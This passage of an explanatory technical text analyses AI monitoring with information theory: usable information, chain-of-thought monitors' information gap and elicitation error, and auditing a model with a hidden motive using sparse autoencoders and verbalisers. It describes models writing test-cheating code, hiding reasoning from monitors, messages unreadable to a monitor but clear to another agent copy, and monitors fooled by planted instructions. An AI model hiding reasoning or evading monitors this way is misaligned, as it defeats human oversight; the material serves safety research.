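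The limit mostly doesn't affect a monitor's relevant information, because a yes-or-no Y has at most 1 bit. It does affect the rate, which can be thousands of bits. The variational bottleneck avoids the limit by bounding the rate from above, which is possible because the encoder's probabilities are known.

Shamir, Sabato and Tishby studied the bottleneck's own estimates in 2010. For a code with |T| possible codewords, they showed that the error in the estimated relevant information is at most of the order of

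|T|·|Y| / √n

for n samples, leaving out constants and logarithms. The number of possible observations doesn't matter, so a short code is easy to evaluate even if X is an activation with 65,536 bits. But each extra bit of code doubles |T| and so quadruples the samples needed. A 1-bit flag is easy to check this way. An NLA description with 450 bits of content has about 2⁴⁵⁰ possible versions, and the guarantee is then worthless.

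### Information that a given reader can use

Suppose Y is a fair bit, such as whether an encrypted message asks for something harmful. With a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message, the encrypted text carries 0 bits about Y. With public-key encryption, the encrypted text and the public key together determine the message, so their mutual information with Y is a full bit, but a monitor without the private key still can't predict Y better than a coin toss.

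Usable information, which Xu and colleagues defined in 2020, separates these cases from readable text. It starts with a class V of predictors, such as all linear probes, or all programs that finish within a day. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average logarithmic loss that any predictor in V can reach when it sees X, and H_V(Y) the lowest it can reach without X. Then

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

| What the monitor has | Mutual information with Y | Usable information for a practical program |
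| --- | --- | --- |
| One-time-pad text | 0 | 0 |
| Public-key encrypted text | 1 bit | about 0 |
| Decrypted text | 1 bit | 1 bit, if the request is clear |

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. Otherwise, usable information can be smaller, and processing the data can increase it. For example, decryption computes a fixed function of the encrypted text, so by the data-processing inequality it can't add mutual information. But it raises usable information from about 0 bits to 1 bit.

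Something similar happens with activations. The number h from the section on monitors averaged zero for both harmless and harmful texts but had variance 1 in one class and 4 in the other. It carries 0.134 bits about the class, but a linear probe can use none of this information. If a compressor outputs h², the probe can use all 0.134 bits, even though squaring discards the sign of h.

This also helps interpret the theorem about prompts. The last activation determines the whole text in principle, but a reader with limited time may be able to recover only a little of it.

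Usable information is also easier to measure, because one can train a predictor from the class V and check its loss on new data. If the training goes badly, the measurement is too low. The measure's weakness is that the result holds only for the chosen V. For example, a message can be useless to a monitor but clear to another copy of the agent that wrote it.

### Two ways for a monitor to fall short

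*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar argument to monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. The model receives a prompt X, writes reasoning Z and then produces an output O, such as code. The monitor sees X and Z and must predict Y, such as whether the code cheats its tests.

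The reasoning can help only if it holds information about Y beyond what the prompt gives. The gain in accuracy for an ideal monitor is at most

√(2·I(Y;Z|X))

with the information in natural-log units. It isn't enough that the reasoning affects the output. A model might use its reasoning only to choose variable names, which tells the monitor something about the code and nothing about cheating.

Real monitors do worse than the ideal one, and Anwar and colleagues attribute the shortfall to two errors. The information gap measures how badly the monitor predicts the output from the reasoning, and the elicitation error measures how badly it judges an output it already knows. Both are average Kullback–Leibler divergences, and their sum is an upper bound on the divergence between the ideal monitor's probabilities and the real monitor's.

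Suppose that after a certain piece of reasoning, the model writes cheating code 90% of the time. The monitor misreads the reasoning and puts the probability of cheating at only 40%, which is an information gap of 0.55. It labels cheating code as cheating with probability 0.8 and honest code as cheating with probability 0.1, which gives an elicitation error of 0.21. Overall, the monitor gives cheating a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38 and flags nothing, so it is wrong 90% of the time.

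| What we fix | Monitor's probability of cheating | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.38 | Honest |
| Elicitation error only | 0.40 | Honest |
| Information gap only | 0.73 | Cheating |

In this example, a monitor that understood the reasoning would help, but a better judge of code would not. The paper's upper bound on lost accuracy is √(2ε), where ε is the divergence from the ideal monitor. This bound exceeds 100% when ε is above 0.5, so it gives no guarantee here, where ε is 0.59.

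Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem today, because current models are not very good at hiding their reasoning in innocent-looking text. Known failures include monitors that accepted misleading rationalisations or followed instructions planted in the text. If a model does learn to hide its reasoning, the information gap can become the larger problem. Using the same model as its own monitor removes that gap by construction, because the model predicts its own outputs correctly, but it may still judge them badly.

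The split also helps with monitors that read activations. Bowkis and Africa found evidence of cheating in a monitor's activations that was absent from its stated verdict. This looks like elicitation error, since the information was present but unused. A probe trained on the wrong kind of example has the same problem.

Both errors can change after deployment, and training a model against a monitor can weaken the monitor.

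### Compressors outside their training data

An SAE or NLA learns from a sample of activations, and earlier sections described SAE entries that failed on French text and on unfamiliar jailbreaks. The audit of the model with a hidden motive gives a cleaner comparison. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that in earlier work on the same audit, AI agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the documents about the fictitious Oxford study.

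That is a problem for auditors, who most want help when they don't know which documents matter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the successful SAE worked mainly as an elaborate way of searching the training data, which an auditor who has the data can do directly.

NLAs avoid part of this problem because the verbaliser starts as a copy of the audited model, but their results depend on which layer they read. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, which the researchers chose because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. That work found no such feature in later layers, which fits the failure of the NLA that read a later layer.

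Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that the later layer's activations almost surely still determine the prompt, and with the model's weights one could recompute the earlier layer from them. The later layer therefore still contained the information in principle. The change was probably in how much of the activation the information took up or how easily the verbaliser could read it. An auditor of a new model might not know in advance which layer to choose.

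The result also depended on when training stopped. Mentions of reward models generally became more common as the NLA trained, but they spiked about halfway through, and the researchers don't know why. They had a known answer to compare against, which an auditor of a new model would not have.

The Claude NLAs were trained on about 95% ordinary documents, with the rest being transcripts of earlier Claude models, but the audits applied them to conversations and coding sessions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues didn't test how much this mismatch matters. For the open models, half of the activations used in reinforcement learning came from chats.

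Question-answering decoders have a related weakness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some of them first to reproduce the text before an activation and then to answer questions about it. In one test, after two or three million examples of the first task, the decoders ignored the question and tried to reproduce the text instead. Rewording a question could shift scores by about 10% in either direction.

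The evidence is more encouraging when the model changes only slightly. NLAs seem to transfer well between fine-tuned copies of a model. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) tested SAEs on pruned models, which have had weights removed to save computing power. They removed half of the weights in the attention and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, then compared the original SAEs with new ones trained on the pruned models.

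The old SAEs were only slightly worse overall, and on one measure of how well reconstructions preserve the model's predictions, the old SAE scored higher than the new one (0.852 versus 0.824). But the pruned models had learned nothing new, and the researchers trained the new SAEs on the same text as the old ones. The hidden-motive model was a much harder test because it had learned a concept that was missing from the generic SAE's training text.
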